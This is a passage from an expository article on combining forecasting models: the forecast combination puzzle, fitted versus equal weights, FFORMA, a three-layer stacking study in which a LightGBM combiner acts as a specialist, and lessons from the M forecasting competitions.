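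$$\text{ADT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \text{MSE}_i - \frac{\kappa}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Div}_{i,j},$$

where Div is Kang and colleagues' diversity measure and κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 1, this is exactly the squared error of the equal-weight ensemble. A smaller κ gives less credit for disagreement. The method repeatedly removes the model whose departure lowers the score the most, so a model with a high error can stay if it differs enough from the rest.

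Before that, the method discards any model whose absolute errors vary much more than those of the others. The aim is to exclude unreliable models, but a specialist that is excellent in some conditions and poor in others also has widely varying errors. This step could therefore remove the kind of model a varied portfolio is meant to include.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Fitted weights often fail to beat equal weights, even though equal weights are one of the options the fitting procedure can choose. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding that the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of past data.

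The most common explanation is that forecasters cannot estimate the best weights accurately enough. For two models, let w be the weight on one of them, w* its best value, and D the variance of the difference between their errors. The Bates–Granger formula for the variance of the combined error can be rewritten as

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + D\,(w-w^*)^2.$$

The last term is the error variance added by using the wrong weight. Equal weights differ from w* by a fixed amount, ½ − w*, while an estimated weight differs by a random amount that can be larger or smaller. If the errors are normal and independent from one period to the next, estimating the weight from n past periods raises the expected error variance by V(w*)/(n − 2). Estimation is worthwhile only if this increase is smaller than the increase from using equal weights.

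The table compares two pairs of models, the second from the earlier two-model example. In both pairs, the stronger model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Similar models | Very different models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the weaker model's errors | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of errors | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Best weight on the weaker model | 0.405 | 0.234 |
| Error variance with the best weights | 0.818 | 0.871 |
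| Error variance with equal weights | 0.828 | 1.038 |
| Past periods needed for estimation to beat equal weights | 85 | 8 |

For the similar models, even perfect weights would reduce the error variance by only about 1%, and a forecaster with monthly data would need seven years of past forecasts before estimating the weights became worthwhile. Eight months would be enough for the very different models. The puzzle is therefore strongest among models of similar quality. When a specialist is much more accurate than the other models, the best weights are far from equal, and even a rough estimate of them can improve on equal weights.

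In 2009, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showed that estimation error can make estimated weights vary so much that they often end up further from the best weights than equal weights are, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains. In 2011, Graham Elliott calculated the largest possible gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones, and found that it was often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. Weights can also go out of date when a change in the economy or the market alters which model is better.

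The standard proof that the best weights beat equal ones treats the weights as fixed numbers, but real weights depend on the data used to estimate them. In 2016, Gerda Claeskens and colleagues instead treated the weights as random and analysed their choice and estimation together, as *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes. The combined forecast can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. It is therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the best single model.

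The more recent *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when forecasters fit the models first and the weights afterwards, estimating the weights adds almost no variability to the usual tests of forecast accuracy. Uncertainty in the models can easily hide the effect of even large differences in weights. On this view, some studies that found no benefit from fitted weights may have failed to detect one.

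### More observations for each weight

If estimation error is the cause, more data should solve the problem. With M models and n independent validation values, estimating unrestricted weights that sum to one raises the expected error variance by a fraction of about (M − 1)/(n − M), under the same assumptions as before. A retailer with eleven models, 1,000 products and five one-week validation windows would have 35 validation values for each product, or 35,000 in all.

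| Weights | Number to estimate | Validation values per weight | Expected rise in error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for the dataset | 10 | 3,500 | 0.03% |
| One set for each of the seven days of the horizon | 70 | 500 | 0.2% |
| One set for each product | 10,000 | 3.5 | 42% |

The actual loss of accuracy from estimating the weights would be larger, because different products' errors in the same week are not independent. There would still be more than enough data to estimate one set of weights for the whole dataset, but not enough to estimate unrestricted weights for each product. Many of the studies behind the puzzle forecast a single economic series and have only a few dozen past forecasts from which to estimate the weights. A dataset with thousands of series provides many more, and Bosch and colleagues also found that trained combiners beat simple averages in that setting.

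More data does not guarantee a large improvement, though, because the best weights may be close to equal. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) tested this in *The Simulacrum* by simulating series that mixed an exponential smoothing process with an ARIMA process in random proportions, with both processes subject to the same random shocks. They trained a neural network directly on these mixtures to forecast them as accurately as possible. They compared it with an equal-weight average of two other networks, one trained only on exponential smoothing processes and one only on ARIMA processes.

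On real yearly and quarterly data, the specially trained network beat equal weights on 48% to 59% of series, depending on the dataset. In the M4 competition data, it did so on 50.7% of yearly series and 50.3% of quarterly series. Montero-Manso and Scharth describe the gains as modest and consistent with the estimation-error explanation.

This is good evidence that equal weights are hard to beat for two similar models and short series (the simulated series had at most 64 values). It is weaker evidence about specialists, because exponential smoothing and ARIMA both forecast from a series' own past values and often give similar forecasts, so neither is likely to be much more accurate than the other. The share of series won also does not measure the size of the gains.

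### Weights for each series

An ensemble with separate weights for each series could give a model a high weight for umbrellas, which it forecasts well, and a low weight for bread, which it forecasts poorly. AutoGluon has a version of greedy selection that fits a separate ensemble to each series and gives any new series the average of the weights. Its documentation recommends this version for datasets whose series differ a lot in their patterns or noise. But, as in the retailer's case, each series may have only a few dozen validation values, so its weights may be inaccurate. Greedy weights cannot be negative, which limits the effect of these errors but does not eliminate it.

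Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, tested methods that combine forecasts for one series at a time. They used 3,568 series, mostly hourly or half-hourly, and forecast 18 steps ahead. For each series they trained 40 models, dropped the quarter that performed worst on validation data, and combined the other 30 with equal weights or one of eight other rules. Most of those rules updated the weights as new observations arrived.

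Only two rules had a lower median error than equal weights. One weighted models by their accuracy over the latest 50 observations. The other, ADE, trained a random forest for each model to predict that model's error, then gave more weight to models with low predicted errors. ADE beat equal weights by more than 1% on about 40% of series and lost to them by more than 1% on about 25%. Rules that picked a single model ranked near the bottom.

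Five of the eight rules beat equal weights one step ahead, but only two did at 18 steps. Recent accuracy is probably a better guide to the next hour than to the next day. The equal-weight ensemble was also stronger than an average of all the models, because Cerqueira and Torgo had already removed the worst ones for each series. The baseline therefore already included some of the benefit of adapting to the series.

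### Weights for each variable in intensive care

Forecasters can get finer weights without running out of data by sharing them across many similar series. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, did this for patients in intensive care. They used five hospital databases and forecast up to 94 variables, including heart rate, laboratory results and drug doses, over the next 24 hours. Each variable had its own weights, which all the patients in a database shared. They could therefore estimate the weights for a variable such as heart rate from thousands of patients' records.

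The data included measurements for only 9% to 19% of the combinations of variable and hour. The portfolio had 14 models, including several neural networks, two pretrained models, one rule that repeats the last value and another that always predicts the average. Fracarolli and Riezler fitted the weights on validation data and fixed their choice of combiner before looking at the test data.

The table gives the reduction in squared error compared with the best single model, averaged over the five databases.

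| Combiner | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Best model for each variable | 3.8% |
| All 14 models, equal weights | 4.8% |
| Best five for the whole database, equal weights | 4.89% |
| Best five for each variable, equal weights | 6.97% |
| Best five for each variable, weights by rank | 7.15% |
| One set of fitted weights for all variables | 7.09% |
| Fitted weights for each variable (chosen in advance) | 8.7% |

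The combiner chosen in advance beat the best single model on all five databases, by 6.1% to 11.0%. Selecting the best model for each variable gave less than half of that gain, partly because it means picking a single model based on 14 noisy validation errors.

Among equal-weight ensembles of five models, choosing the five separately for each variable gained 2.1 percentage points more than using the same five for every variable. Weighting the separately chosen models by rank, in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, added only 0.2 points. When the five were the same for every variable, weighting by rank made the ensemble 0.6 points worse, presumably because the model with the most weight was often not the best for the variable being forecast.

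Fracarolli and Riezler conclude that most of the improvement comes from choosing the right members for each variable, and that precise weights matter less. That seems right, although fitted weights still gained 1.7 points more than five well-chosen models with equal weights. Choosing members is also a coarse form of weighting, because leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero. A forecaster with limited data can at least choose the members first and then weight them equally.

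The fitted weights seem to have found specialists. In one database, heart rate was measured in about 19 of every 24 hours, and the weights were spread across neural networks, with none on repeating the last value. Lactate, a blood test, had about 150 times fewer measurements, and repeating the last value received the largest weight, 0.29, even though this rule was the most accurate on only about 3% of all variable-and-hour combinations with enough data. The gains were also largest for variables with few measurements, averaging 11.9% for the sparsest third of variables and 3.1% for the densest third.

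Sparse variables also have the least reliable fitted weights, so the combiner blended them with rank-based weights. For a variable with n observations, the fitted weights received a share of n/(n + 500) and the rank-based weights received the rest. The fitted weights' share is 95% with 10,000 observations and 17% with 100.

Restricting the weights mattered more than this compromise. Fitted weights constrained to be non-negative and sum to one reduced squared error by 9.16% even without the compromise, and greedy selection did equally well. Almost unrestricted weights reduced it by only 4.9%, and on one database they did 1.8% worse than the best single model. The models' errors had average correlations of 0.82 to 0.87, high enough to make unrestricted weights unstable.

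Fitted weights beat every fixed rule that Fracarolli and Riezler tried, which goes against the puzzle. They attribute this to having far more observations per weight than the studies that established the puzzle. But the advantage over simple rules was small. Weighting all 14 models by their rank on each variable reduced squared error by 7.9%, 0.8 percentage points less than the fitted weights did.

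Equal weights did much worse when one model in the portfolio was clearly stronger than the rest. After the main test, Fracarolli and Riezler added ARIMA, exponential smoothing and a gradient-boosted tree model, and the tree model became the best single model on all five databases. An equal-weight ensemble was between 0.8% better and 2.3% worse than the tree model alone, and never significantly better. Fitted weights were 2.9% to 5.9% better, and the difference was significant on four databases. This matches the two-model calculation, where the best weights are far from equal when one model is far ahead. However, Fracarolli and Riezler designed this extension after seeing the first test results, so the evidence is slightly weaker than for the main comparison.

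### Predicting weights from a series' features

Another way to share data is to learn which kinds of series suit which models. In 1992, Fred Collopy and Scott Armstrong wrote 99 rules for weighting forecasts according to 18 features of a series. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) had a computer learn the relationship instead. Their method is *FFORMA* (feature-based forecast model averaging), the rival in Kang and colleagues' tests. Montero-Manso (2018), in *M4 methodology*, sets out the version for the M4 competition, which trained on the competition's 100,000 series:

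1. Hold back the end of each series in the reference collection.
2. Calculate 42 features from the rest of the series, such as its length, the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern, and how closely each value follows the one before.
3. Fit nine forecasting methods to the same part of the series, forecast the held-back values and record each method's error.
4. Train XGBoost to turn the 42 features into nine weights that give a low weighted average of the recorded errors.
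5. For a new forecast, calculate the features of the full series, obtain the nine weights and use them to average the nine methods' forecasts.

The trees do not output the weights directly. They output a score $s_i$ for each method, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose three methods have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If their errors on the held-back values were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, the weighted average error is 0.903. Training then raises the score of any method whose error is below 0.903 and lowers the others, so the first method gains weight and the other two lose it. XGBoost makes these adjustments for all the reference series together, so a method gains weight on a new series if it did well on reference series with similar features.

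An ensemble can give a specialist a large weight on a new series without first testing it there. For example, it can give a seasonal method a large weight for a product with only three years of monthly sales because that method did well on thousands of other seasonal series.

Like Kang and colleagues' diversity method, the training target leaves out the benefit of errors that cancel. Minimising it fully would put all the weight on the method with the lowest expected error for a given set of features. In practice, the weights stay spread out because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero and Montero-Manso limited how closely the trees could fit the data. He chose settings that were slightly less accurate in cross-validation than the best he found, but less prone to overfitting.

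*Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that FFORMA's error was 14% lower than that of an equal-weight average of the same nine methods. As in Kang and colleagues' comparison, the equal-weight average was a fairly weak baseline because it gave a third of the weight to very simple methods. *FRANS* (2022) reports that FFORMA was also 10% more accurate than selecting a single method, and that removing any one of the nine methods reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. This small loss suggests that the methods overlapped a lot, so the remaining ones could make up for the one removed.

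The method depends on a large reference collection that resembles the series to be forecast. Jerome and Simon's random forest, which failed at a similar task, learned from only 29 datasets, while FFORMA learned from 100,000 series. Some of the 42 features cannot be calculated for series with only a few values. The features also describe the past, and Li and colleagues point out that a series' patterns may change. If a product's seasonal pattern disappears after a change of supplier, FFORMA will continue to favour seasonal methods until the features reflect the change.

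In FFORMA, boosted trees set the weights for combining forecasts made by nine other methods. XGBoost's failure to follow a rising trend badly hurt its forecasts in Jerome and Simon's study. FFORMA avoids this problem because the trees only have to detect the trend, and a method that can follow it supplies the forecast. Boosted trees can also take the base models' forecasts as inputs and output the final forecast directly, but then they can again have difficulty with values outside the training range.

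## A gradient-boosted combiner that did poorly alone but was often chosen

A combiner can be a specialist too. Bosch and colleagues compared eight kinds of combiner in a study presented at the AutoML conference in September 2025. One kind, a LightGBM model that combines other models' forecasts into one, had the worst average error of the eight, yet a larger ensemble often gave it weight. Two of the study's base models also use LightGBM, but they forecast from a series' past values, and this result is not about them.

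### Three layers of models

The first layer has 11 base models: three statistical models, five neural networks trained on each dataset, two gradient-boosted tree models and the pretrained Chronos-Bolt. Bosch and colleagues ran them all with default settings.

The second layer has 31 combiners: the mean and the median, model selection, three averages weighted by validation accuracy, three versions of greedy ensemble selection, 18 linear models and four nonlinear models. The linear models differ mainly in whether their weights vary by series, by step of the horizon or by quantile level. The nonlinear ones are LightGBM and a neural network called RealMLP, each with and without rescaled inputs.

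The third layer uses greedy selection to combine forecasts from a list of 14 combiners. Bosch and colleagues fixed this list before running any experiments. For comparison, they also tested a version of the layer that picks only the combiner with the lowest validation error.

The LightGBM combiner is trained on a table with one row for each series and time step in the validation windows. A shop with daily data for three products and five one-week windows would have 105 rows. The columns are the quantile forecasts of the 11 base models at nine levels, and the target is the true value. A separate set of trees predicts each quantile level.

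Trees can follow a base model in some conditions and ignore it in others. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a shop sells 60 umbrellas on wet days and 20 on dry ones. Model A always forecasts 20. Model B forecasts 60 on wet days and 30 on dry days. The best weighted average of the two models puts all the weight on B, and its mean error is five umbrellas a day. A tree can learn to predict 60 when B's forecast is above 45 and 20 otherwise, which is always right. But if B forecasts 90 for an unusually wet day, the tree still predicts 60.

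### Training each layer on forecasts of new data

A flexible combiner can fit its own training data very closely. If the third layer set its weights on that same data, it would give LightGBM too much weight. Bosch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the five validation windows between the layers in order of time:

1. For each window, train the base models on the data before it and forecast the window.
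2. Train the 14 combiners on the base models' forecasts for windows 1 to 4.
3. Use those combiners to forecast window 5, which they have not trained on.
4. Run greedy selection on the window 5 forecasts to set the third layer's weights.
5. Retrain the combiners on all five windows, keeping the third layer's weights.

The base models trained before window 5 then forecast the test period, and the retrained combiners and the third layer merge these forecasts into a single forecast.

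Because of step 5, the weights come from slightly different versions of the combiners than the ones that make the final forecast. Retraining still helped, since without it three-layer stacking's average relative error rose from 0.945 to 0.950 and its wins fell from 20 datasets to 13.

### Average results

Bosch and colleagues sorted the methods into eight categories and reported the method with the best average rank in each. The table gives geometric mean errors relative to the median of the base forecasts. LightGBM here is the version with rescaled inputs.

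| Method | Quantile error (SQL) | Datasets won | Point error (MASE) | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 7 |
| Model selection | 1.001 | 9 | 1.026 | 8 |
| Average weighted by accuracy | 0.963 | 3 | 0.989 | 2 |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 4 | 0.975 | 4 |
| Linear | 0.947 | 3 | 0.975 | 3 |
| LightGBM | 1.011 | 4 | 1.033 | 5 |
| Selection of one combiner | 0.973 | 1 | 0.967 | 3 |
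| Three-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 0.954 | 17 |

LightGBM has the worst average error on both tasks. For quantile forecasts, this is largely due to one dataset, ten-minute solar data, where its error was 2.9 times the median's. Without that dataset, its average would be about 0.989, slightly better than the median, which it beat on 31 of the 50 datasets.

Three-layer stacking ranked first on far more datasets than any other method, but its average quantile error was only 0.2% lower than the best linear combiner's. It beat the linear combiner on 31 datasets, tied on one and lost on 18. The solar dataset is again much of the reason the average difference is so small, and without it three-layer stacking would be about 1.4% better. For point forecasts, it was 2.2% better across all the datasets.

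These comparisons slightly favour the linear combiner, because it is the best of 18 versions according to the test results, while three-layer stacking had only one version. But three-layer stacking also took much longer to train, with a median of about 12 minutes for quantile forecasts, compared with 11 seconds for the linear combiner. Both figures exclude the time for the base models.

### Evidence that LightGBM is a specialist

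In the third layer, all 14 combiners had a nonzero average weight across the datasets. This is weak evidence for a diverse portfolio, although Bosch and colleagues take it as support. Greedy selection makes 100 picks on each of 50 datasets, so even a useless combiner would probably be picked at least once by chance.

The third layer often chose LightGBM despite its poor average performance, so they infer that it excels on specific datasets. Their error figures for each dataset make it possible to check this.

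LightGBM won outright on four datasets: pedestrian counts, rainfall, Beijing subway passengers and the KDD Cup 2022 data. That count understates how often it was the best single-layer combiner, because three-layer stacking could use LightGBM's forecasts and beat it. The next table therefore leaves out both third-layer methods. Its last column gives each combiner's marginal contribution to the geometric mean error when a forecaster picks the best of the six for each dataset in hindsight.

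| Single-layer combiner | Average relative error | Datasets led, including ties | Rise in hindsight error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Model selection | 1.001 | 12 | 0.8% |
| Average weighted by accuracy | 0.963 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 8 | 0.1% |
| Linear | 0.947 | 10 | 0.1% |
| LightGBM | 1.011 | 11 | 0.9% |

LightGBM has the worst average error of the combiners but contributes the most to the portfolio. On the datasets where it is the best combiner, the next best is typically about 4% worse. The linear combiner has the best average error but adds almost nothing, because on the datasets where it is best, another combiner nearly always comes close.

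Three-layer stacking also did especially well on the 11 datasets where LightGBM led. It came first among the eight methods on seven of them and second on three. Its error was about 5% lower than the linear combiner's on these 11 datasets and about 1% higher on the other 39, so its average advantage over the linear combiner came entirely from the 11.

A further experiment removed the five strongest base models, including Chronos-Bolt and both tree models, and left seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, Theta, DLinear, DeepAR and TiDE. LightGBM then won eight datasets, the most of any single-layer combiner, while the linear combiner won two. Three-layer stacking won 22 and had an average error 3.2% below the linear combiner's. LightGBM may have done well here because weaker base models make more systematic errors, which trees can correct. A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest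 base forecasts, so it cannot correct an error that all of the models share.

### Reasons for doubt

A combiner can have a large weight but make only a small marginal contribution. All 14 combiners work from the same 11 base forecasts, so their forecasts are probably very similar, and the third layer may be able to replace one with another with little loss of accuracy. Fracarolli and Riezler warn against reading much into individual weights because several different sets of weights can be equally good when models' forecasts are highly correlated.

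The 14 also include both versions of LightGBM and one version of RealMLP. If all three do well on the same datasets, removing scaled LightGBM alone might barely change the result. Bosch and colleagues did not run three-layer stacking without LightGBM, so their experiments cannot separate its contribution from that of nonlinear combiners in general. A useful test would be to remove scaled LightGBM alone, then all three together.

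LightGBM may instead have received weight because its errors offset those of the other combiners. That would still be a reason to keep it in the portfolio, but not the one Bosch and colleagues give, which is that LightGBM is a specialist.

Chance could also explain many of LightGBM's leads. Each dataset has only one test window, and Bosch and colleagues used a single random seed. Picking the best method for each dataset after seeing the results favors methods with erratic results, and LightGBM and model selection are two of the most erratic in the table. The run with six base models is only partly independent evidence because it used the same test windows.

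The third-layer method that picks one combiner partly tests whether validation data can identify where LightGBM will do well. Its test error matches LightGBM's to three decimal places on seven datasets, so it almost certainly picked LightGBM there, but LightGBM was the best of the six single-layer combiners on only one of them. On the other ten datasets where LightGBM led, the method picked something else, although its choice had an error within about 1% of LightGBM's or lower on five of them. One validation window was therefore a poor guide to when LightGBM would be the best choice.

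If LightGBM is a specialist, the amount of training data may partly determine where it does well. It was not the best of the eight methods on any of the seven datasets with fewer than 15 series. Its error on those was typically 24% above the best method's, compared with 11% on the other 43 datasets. But having many series does not guarantee success. The M4 monthly data supplies about 2.9 million rows for training the combiner, and LightGBM's error there was more than twice the best method's.

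I expect that repeating the comparison on later test windows would confirm some of LightGBM's advantage, because its leads were fairly large and three-layer stacking benefited on the same datasets. The evidence for any particular dataset is much weaker.

### When the combiners differ most

In Bosch and colleagues' results, most combiners were within 20% of the best method on 39 of the 50 datasets, and three-layer stacking typically came first or second on these. On the other 11, the combiners' accuracy varied widely and three-layer stacking tended to underperform, even though a varied portfolio should help most when combiners differ greatly.

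They do not name the 11 datasets, and their table is sorted by three-layer stacking's error, so the finding would be partly circular if they took the 11 from the bottom of the table. A fairer way to group the datasets is by the ratio between the worst and best errors of the six single-layer combiners, leaving out three-layer stacking. On the 11 datasets with the largest ratios, three-layer stacking won three, compared with 17 of the other 39. Its error was about 6% higher than the linear combiner's on the 11 and about 2% lower on the rest. Without the solar dataset, the two methods were about equal on the other ten. These results support a milder version of the finding, in which three-layer stacking lost its advantage when the combiners differed most but did much worse only on the solar data.

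Bosch and colleagues suspect that the third layer had too little validation data. This is plausible because the layer sets its weights using one short window, and wrong weights reduce accuracy more when the combiners differ a lot.

The solar data may be an extreme case. Each of its 137 series has one year of ten-minute readings (52,560 in total), and the horizon is 96 readings, or 16 hours. If the series start at midnight, the test period runs from 8 a.m. to midnight on the last day, and the third layer's only window runs from 4 p.m. the day before to 8 a.m., when it is mostly dark. Weights that work at night may be useless for forecasting daytime output. Three-layer stacking had 2.2 times the median's error on this dataset, while greedy selection on the base models, which used all five windows, was only 10% worse than the median. LightGBM also trained on all five windows and still did badly,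 so the dark window can explain why the third layer gave it weight, but not why its forecasts were poor.

Bosch and colleagues varied the total number of windows from one to five. Three-layer stacking was already the best method with two windows, and LightGBM gained the most from additional ones. But the third layer used a single window throughout, so this experiment does not test their explanation. Adding older windows could also make forecasts worse. Model selection did best with only the latest window, which suggests that older data was less representative of the test period.

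Forecasters can now try other ways of dividing the windows between layers, because AutoGluon's *Version 1.5.0* added multi-layer stacking as an option. An example in the *TimeSeriesPredictor.fit* documentation uses two windows for the combiners and three for the layer above them. On the solar data, a second window for the third layer would have been enough to include most of a day's sunlight.

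## What forecasting competitions show

In a forecasting competition, many teams forecast the same series, and the organisers score every entry by the same rule on outcomes that no team has seen. This makes competitions a tougher test than most research papers, where the people who propose a method also choose its rivals and can look at the test data. M5, a 2020 competition to forecast Walmart's sales, shows that hidden outcomes make a difference. Teams could submit many entries, but the organisers scored only one from each team, fixed before the results came out. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark. If the organisers had scored each team's best entry, 672 would have beaten it.

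Competitions are weaker evidence about why an entry did well. Skilled teams usually combine models, but they also tend to prepare their data more carefully and validate more thoroughly. If 70% of the strong teams combined models and combining had no effect, combinations would still take about 70% of the top places. A high-placed ensemble therefore does not prove that combining helped, let alone that the variety of its models did.

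Luck creates a smaller bias in the other direction. The winner of a large competition is usually lucky as well as skilled, and single models have a better chance of a lucky win because their results tend to be more erratic than those of averages.

### The first three Makridakis competitions

The best-known competitions are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. They grew out of a 1979 study in which Makridakis and Michèle Hibon found that simple statistical methods were at least as accurate as complex ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that academic statisticians did not welcome this result.

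The first M competition compared 15 methods, and nine variations of them, on 1,001 series. The ranking depended on the error measure, and accuracy also depended on how far ahead the methods had to forecast. Averages of several methods' forecasts were, on the whole, more accurate than the individual methods they combined, and they did well against the other methods. M2 had only 29 series but ran in real time, and its results were similar.

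M3, published in 2000, tested 24 methods on 3,003 series and again led to similar conclusions. Theta, a simple method, had an average percentage error about one point below that of ARIMA. The best method was only 4% more accurate than an average of three forms of exponential smoothing. Those three methods are closely related, so M3 is better evidence for averaging forecasts than for using varied methods.

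### M4: combinations beat pure machine learning

M4, held in 2018, was far larger, with 100,000 series, about 95,000 of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Teams received no outside information such as prices or promotions. There were 49 competitors, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

The main benchmark, Comb, was the same average of three forms of exponential smoothing. The table compares several entries with Comb using symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the true value.

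| Entry | Place | Improvement over Comb |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network | 1 | 9.4% |
| FFORMA | 2 | about 7% |
| Median of four statistical methods | 6 | more than 5% |
| Six pure machine-learning entries | lower | none |

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. This count would be more informative alongside the share of combinations among all entries. If most teams combined models, we would expect roughly 12 of the top 17 to be combinations by chance.

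Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid model. Exponential smoothing tracked the level and seasonal pattern of each series, while a neural network learned from many series at once. The hybrid's success is evidence that two model families can make up for each other's weaknesses, but it isn't evidence about averaging separate forecasts, because Smyl trained the two parts together as one model.

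FFORMA, which uses boosted trees to weight other methods' forecasts, came second in M4. The sixth-placed entry, by Fotios Petropoulos and Ivan Svetunkov, is more informative about plain averaging because it took the median of four statistical methods and had no weights to fit. In their report on M5, Makridakis and colleagues describe M4's top two methods as about as accurate as this median. That seems fair for FFORMA, but the winning hybrid beat Comb by considerably more than the median did.

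None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat a naive forecast that repeats the last value after adjusting for seasonality. A forecaster who built a portfolio from these results might well have left machine learning out, except to set the weights.

### How similar the best M4 methods were

Researchers later reran the ten best M4 methods on all 100,000 series. For each series, they correlated the errors of each pair of methods across the forecast horizon, then averaged the correlations over all series of the same frequency.

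FFORMA's errors correlated strongly with those of the methods in third, fifth, seventh and tenth place. The researchers attribute this to shared component methods, since several of these entries also used ARIMA or Theta. The errors of Smyl's winning hybrid correlated only weakly with those of the other nine methods on yearly and quarterly series. The researchers attribute this to Smyl discarding the oldest data, keeping no more than 60 years of a yearly series. The hybrid's neural network is another likely reason.

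Weak correlations suggest that the hybrid and the other methods would have combined well. FFORMA's average percentage error was about 3% higher than the hybrid's. If the standard deviations of their errors had the same ratio, the Bates–Granger formula would give FFORMA a positive weight at any error correlation below about 0.97.

However, the researchers measured correlations without testing combinations, and their method may exaggerate how different the errors were. A correlation within one series ignores each method's average error on that series, so two methods that both forecast far too low throughout can still have weakly correlated errors.

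On the hardest daily, monthly, quarterly and yearly series, the ten methods mostly made nearly the same errors. These series had departed sharply from their past patterns, and all ten methods missed the change, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected it. The winning hybrid was the least accurate of the ten on some of the series the researchers examined.

### M5: a win for variations on one model

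M5 is the hardest competition to reconcile with the case for varied model families. It is the retail competition that Hewamalage and colleagues studied, and it covered 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, plus totals at eleven higher levels, such as stores and product categories. The data suit gradient-boosted trees because the series covered the same dates and often moved together, and teams had information on prices, promotions and special events.

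The best benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts to get the totals. The table compares the five leading entries with this benchmark.

| Place | Models | Forecasts averaged per series | Improvement over benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM | 6 | 22.4% |
| 2 | LightGBM, adjusted using a neural network | 5 | 21.3% |
| 3 | Neural networks | 43 | 20.2% |
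| 4 | LightGBM | 1 | 20.1% |
| 5 | LightGBM, adjusted to match recent sales | 1 | 20.1% |

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with an equally weighted average of forecasts from six LightGBM models, which shared a model family but differed in training data and forecasting strategy. For milk sold in one store, for example, two models would have been trained on all of that store's sales, two on its food sales, and two on sales from a single food department. In each pair, one model used its own forecasts for earlier days as inputs for later days, and the other did not.

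Im's lead over the benchmark came mostly from using a model that suited the data, and only a small part came from averaging. The teams in fourth and fifth place used a single LightGBM forecast for each series and beat the benchmark by 20.1%. Im's error was about 3% lower than theirs, and some of that difference may have come from other choices, such as inputs and settings.

The runner-up combined two model families. Its LightGBM models used the calendar and prices but not past sales. A neural network called N-BEATS forecast the higher levels from past sales alone, and the team scaled the LightGBM forecasts to follow the network's trend. The third-placed team used only neural networks. It trained 12, saved several versions of them at different points in training, and averaged the resulting 43 forecasts. Its error was only about 3% higher than Im's, so neural networks could also do well on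 this data.

Less is known about the entries further down. The organisers state in their published report, quoted in *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024), that all 50 top-performing methods used machine learning. But in the 2020 version of the report, they say they could obtain descriptions of only 17 of them. Most of those 17 used LightGBM in ways similar to Im's. Exceptions included the team in 16th place, which chose between LightGBM and a statistical model for each series, and the team in 17th, which averaged LightGBM with a regression model.

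Im's winning entry did not dominate the others. Among the 50 leading teams, it was the most accurate at four of the twelve aggregation levels but ranked only 11th for individual products in individual stores. The runner-up was the most accurate at four other levels and ranked 48th for those products. The team with the best forecast of total sales finished 28th overall.

These reversals made little difference to accuracy, though. Picking the best of the 50 teams at each level in hindsight would have lowered the error from 0.521 to 0.508, about 2%. Some of that gain is luck, because the highest level consists of one series.

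The ranking also depended on the scoring rule. M5's official measure gave more weight to series with higher sales revenue. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the teams on each series and averaged the ranks, the entries that had finished 8th, 10th and 11th did best. Im's entry was significantly worse than the best of these.

Exponential smoothing remained competitive for individual products. On average, the 50 leading teams were 40% better than the benchmark at forecasting total sales but only 3% better at the three most detailed levels, where some did worse. Averaging helped the statistical methods too, since a combination of exponential smoothing and ARIMA beat either method alone.

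### Why machine learning did better in M5

Pure machine learning did worse than a simple average in the M4 competition in 2018 but won M5 in 2020. Differences in the data are one likely reason. M5 included outside variables and information about how the series were related, and *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reports that some practitioners blamed machine learning's poor results in M4 on the lack of both.

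The entrants and their software also changed. M5 ran on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes, and LightGBM was already a favourite there. Better neural network software had also become available, and Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tested it on the old M3 data in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*. They trained 50 networks of each of four designs and took the median of the forecasts. These combinations were more accurate than most standard methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but took much longer to run.

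This is weaker evidence than a win in a live competition, because M3's outcomes had been public for two decades. But it suggests that a model family's ranking can improve while the data stay the same. A forecaster who drops a family after one poor result may therefore need to reconsider it later.

### M6: averaging overconfident forecasts

M4 and M5 each scored teams on a single test period. M6 scored them twelve times, once every four weeks from March 2022, on 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. The organisers ranked the 100 assets by return in each period and divided them into five groups of 20. Teams forecast the probability that each asset would fall in each group.

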